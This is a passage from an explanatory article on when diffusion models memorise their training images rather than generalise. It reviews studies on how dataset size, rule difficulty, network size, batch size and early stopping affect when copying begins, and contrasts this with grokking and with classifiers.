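where p is the number of random units, d the number of values in each input, and Δ the variance of the noise. When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the directions that affect the loss form two groups.

| Directions | Typical size of λ | Learning time | Effect of learning them |
|---|---|---|---|
| About d | p/d | About 1/Δ | Training and test loss both fall |
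| About n | p/n | About n/(dΔ) | Training loss falls, test loss rises |

The first group depends only on the data distribution, so the time needed to learn it does not change with the size of the training set. The second group has about one direction per training example, and the network learns them more slowly as the training set grows. When each input has 100 numbers, the learning time for the second group is on the order of 8 times that of the first with 800 examples, and 80 times with 8,000.

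*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) independently reached the same conclusion for a more general class of models. At low noise, memorising means learning a small correction around each training image that pulls nearby noisy images towards it. With n training images, each correction matters only for noisy versions of one image, or 1/n of the training data. The signal for learning it is therefore n times weaker than if every example contributed.

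Networks took longer to memorise larger training sets even when every update used every image. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this because, with a fixed batch size, a network sees each image less often when there are more images, which could by itself delay memorisation. At their usual batch size of 512, 300 steps per image amount to about 150,000 passes through the training set, whatever its size. With the whole set in every update, the number of steps equalled the number of times the network had seen each image, and memorisation time still grew in proportion to n for 128 to 512 images. Favero and colleagues likewise found almost the same memorisation time with small batches as with the whole training set.

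Marion and Wu's results conflict with this. In their networks, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorising began, suggesting that the timing depends on the number of passes through the training set. They used batches of only 16 to 128 images from sets of at least 2,048. Gradients from such small batches may be so noisy that adding images to each batch speeds up learning, an effect that would fade in larger batches. Neither team tested this explanation. All three studies still found that memorisation time grows with the training set at a fixed batch size.

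### Stopping early

Favero and colleagues tested much larger networks, with about 500 million parameters, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR10 images. Training and validation loss fell together at first and then separated, at a time roughly proportional to the number of images. By the end of training, between 1% and 100% of the generated images were copies, depending on the size of the training set. When they stopped training on 16,384 images as the losses separated, the network made no copies and had an FID of 5.4, close to its best. Measurements on sets of up to 2,048 images predicted this stopping time to within 12%.

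The networks that copied everything at the end of training clearly had the capacity to memorise, yet they had generalised earlier in the same run. This is good evidence against the view that only small networks generalise.

To check what the networks had learned before copying began, Favero and colleagues trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same random noise. Early in training, the two networks produced nearly identical faces. When memorising began, their outputs diverged and each network's images became more like its own training set. The early solution therefore depended on what faces have in common rather than on the particular faces in the training set.

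The results were similar for a diffusion model that generates text and for Stable Diffusion after further training on a small set of images.

Stopping training early cannot make up for too little data, however. Favero and colleagues also trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. In one version, learning every rule should in theory take about 4,096 strings. A network trained on 256 strings produced valid ones only when it copied them from the training data, while a network trained on 16,384 first produced new valid strings and began copying later. In a grammar with more levels, a network trained on about a tenth of the required data learned the lower levels but never the highest ones. Its strings followed all the rules only once it had started copying. Stopping before copying begins can therefore give new output that is only partly correct.

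### Making the rule harder

More data lengthens the window by delaying memorisation. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) instead delayed generalisation by making the rule harder. Their images had 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of equal size, and every group had to contain an even number of pixels of one colour. Larger groups make the rule harder to learn.

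Each extra pixel per group made the network take about ten times as long to learn the rule, from about 1,000 steps for groups of two to 100,000 for groups of four. Memorisation time hardly changed. It depended on the number of training images N, approximately as

memorisation time ≈ 35 × N^1.14 steps

For 4,096 images, this is about 460,000 steps. With groups of six, the two times were close together. The network failed to learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 images because it memorised them first, but it succeeded with larger sets. With groups of nine or more, even the largest network failed to learn the rule within a million steps.

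These results support the learning-speed account, because a harder rule changed the outcome even though the number of images, their size and the network stayed the same. More data then restored generalisation by delaying memorisation. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-style transformers, which generalised and memorised faster, with less time between the two.

The networks generalised at the level of whole images, but they could have done so by memorising a short list of valid pixel groups. A group of four pixels has only eight valid patterns, and a group of six has 32, so a large training set contains all of them many times. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that networks produced valid groups that were absent from the training set. The new images were mostly new combinations of groups from that set.

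### Model size, batch size and learning rate

Marion and Wu trained networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters on CIFAR10, varying four settings. They defined the start of memorising as the point where test loss separates from training loss. They measured quality by the smallest distance between the overall statistics of the generated and real images before that point.

| Change | Start of memorising, in steps | Best quality before memorising |
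|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Earlier | Better |
| Larger batches | Earlier, in proportion | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Later than a proportional speed-up would imply | Better |

Adding data and enlarging the network both improve image quality, but they move the start of memorising in opposite directions. The ratio of capacity to data therefore cannot explain both the better quality and the change in when memorising starts.

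Marion and Wu conjecture that most practical training runs end before memorising begins, because the datasets are so large. At 300 steps per image, a billion images would take 300 billion steps, although the rate differs between networks. They consider the question of why large diffusion models do not memorise "largely resolved". But *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), in its discussion of earlier work, calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise and, if so, why.

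Separating novelty from quality, as Marion and Wu do, makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Late memorisation explains why the images are new, but not why they are good, since random noise would also be new. For Marion and Wu, the main open question is why the images are good.

The conjecture is extrapolated from small datasets and concerns a training set as a whole, so individual images can be exceptions. Gu and colleagues cite a study that found 50 memorised training images among 175 million pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, and other work that links copying to duplicates in the training data. Favero and colleagues' argument suggests that duplicates are copied because a repeated image contributes more than 1/n of the training signal.

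Further training on a small dataset can also make a model memorise. Stable Diffusion had originally trained on billions of images. Gu and colleagues retrained its image-generating part on 400 pictures, naming the type of object in each prompt, and 47% of its output was then copied. When they used the same method with 2,000 pictures, 0.2% was copied.

### The separate size limit

Learning speed is not the only reason networks avoid memorising. In the random-features model, a network with fewer units than training examples cannot represent the optimum of the training loss closely enough to copy those examples, even with unlimited training. It still overfits somewhat, but much less than a larger network would.

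Bonnaire and colleagues looked for the same limit in their image networks by finding, at each stage of training, the dataset size above which the networks produced no copies. This boundary rose as training continued, and they report that it had levelled off by 2 million steps. Wider networks had a higher limit. As with the second threshold in transformers, the evidence comes from finite runs. If only the rule of 300 steps per image applied, the main network's boundary would be at about 6,700 images after 2 million steps. A boundary near that size could still be rising, so only one that stays well below it would clearly indicate a lack of capacity.

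Gu and colleagues' results also suggest some kind of limit. They trained their networks for the same number of passes through every dataset, so networks trained on larger datasets took proportionally more steps. If memorisation time were proportional to dataset size, copying should have begun after the same number of passes for every dataset. But networks trained on 2,000 images made noticeable copies within 4,000 passes, while a network trained on 50,000 images made none in 12,000 passes. Marion and Wu found that once copying has begun, it also spreads more slowly in larger datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

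*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a newer account based on capacity. It compares the training loss of a memorising model with that of a generalising one. For networks too small to reach the exact optimum, it predicts the size at which memorising gives the lower loss and becomes predominant. The prediction concerns which solution fits the training data better, not how quickly a network learns either one.

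Size and speed are also hard to separate in practice. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a network 4,096 units wide memorised over 95% of its data points within 4,000 passes, while one 256 units wide had barely reached 10% after 100,000. The narrow network may have lacked capacity, learned too slowly, or both. The wider networks also took slightly longer to produce new valid samples, which left less time between generalisation and memorisation. Bonnaire and colleagues, by contrast, found that greater width shortened the time to generalise and the time to memorise equally.

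### Why the order is the reverse of grokking

In grokking, the rule and the memorised list both fit the training data, so a network can replace the list with the rule without making mistakes on that data. In a diffusion model, the generalising solution always has a higher training loss than the exact optimum, which copies the training images. Gradient descent therefore keeps pushing the network towards memorising after it has generalised. Similarly, a network trained on Markov chains gets a lower training loss by storing the chains than by counting transitions.

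Weight decay therefore also has a different role. In modular addition, it helps a network switch to the rule, whereas in Gu and colleagues' diffusion models, it prevents the network from reaching the memorising solution. Weak weight decay hardly affected copying in these models, but strong weight decay reduced it from 92% to 14% with 1,000 training images.

### What does not carry over from classifiers

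A classifier can store wrong labels and still generalise because, at least in Farné and colleagues' model, the stored corrections apply almost only at the training examples. A diffusion model lacks this separation because it trains on noisy versions of its images, which spread over the same space it must cross to generate new ones. If it learns the exact correction everywhere in that space, it always ends up generating a training image.

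Double descent is therefore no reason to expect large diffusion models to avoid memorisation. A larger model may generate better images before memorisation begins, but it usually starts copying sooner, and these experiments provide no evidence that adding parameters would make a model generate new images again once its output is fully memorised.

Images also contain far more information than labels do. The random ImageNet labels that Zhang and colleagues' network mostly fitted contain about 10 bits each, or 13 million bits in total, while the uncompressed images in the much smaller CIFAR10 dataset contain about 1.2 billion bits. A network that can memorise a dataset's labels may therefore be far too small to memorise its images.

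The usual test of generalisation, performance on held-out data, can fail to detect memorisation in image generators. A classifier that has only memorised does badly on held-out images, but a generator that copies its training images produces images whose overall statistics closely resemble those of the held-out ones. Marion and Wu found that the distance from generated images to real ones was almost the same whether they used training or held-out images, even as the model went from generating new images to copying. In some runs, both distances fell, rose and fell again during training. This resembles double descent, except that in the usual kind training error keeps falling while test error rises. They looked for a cause by measuring the loss separately at different noise levels, but found no clear pattern.
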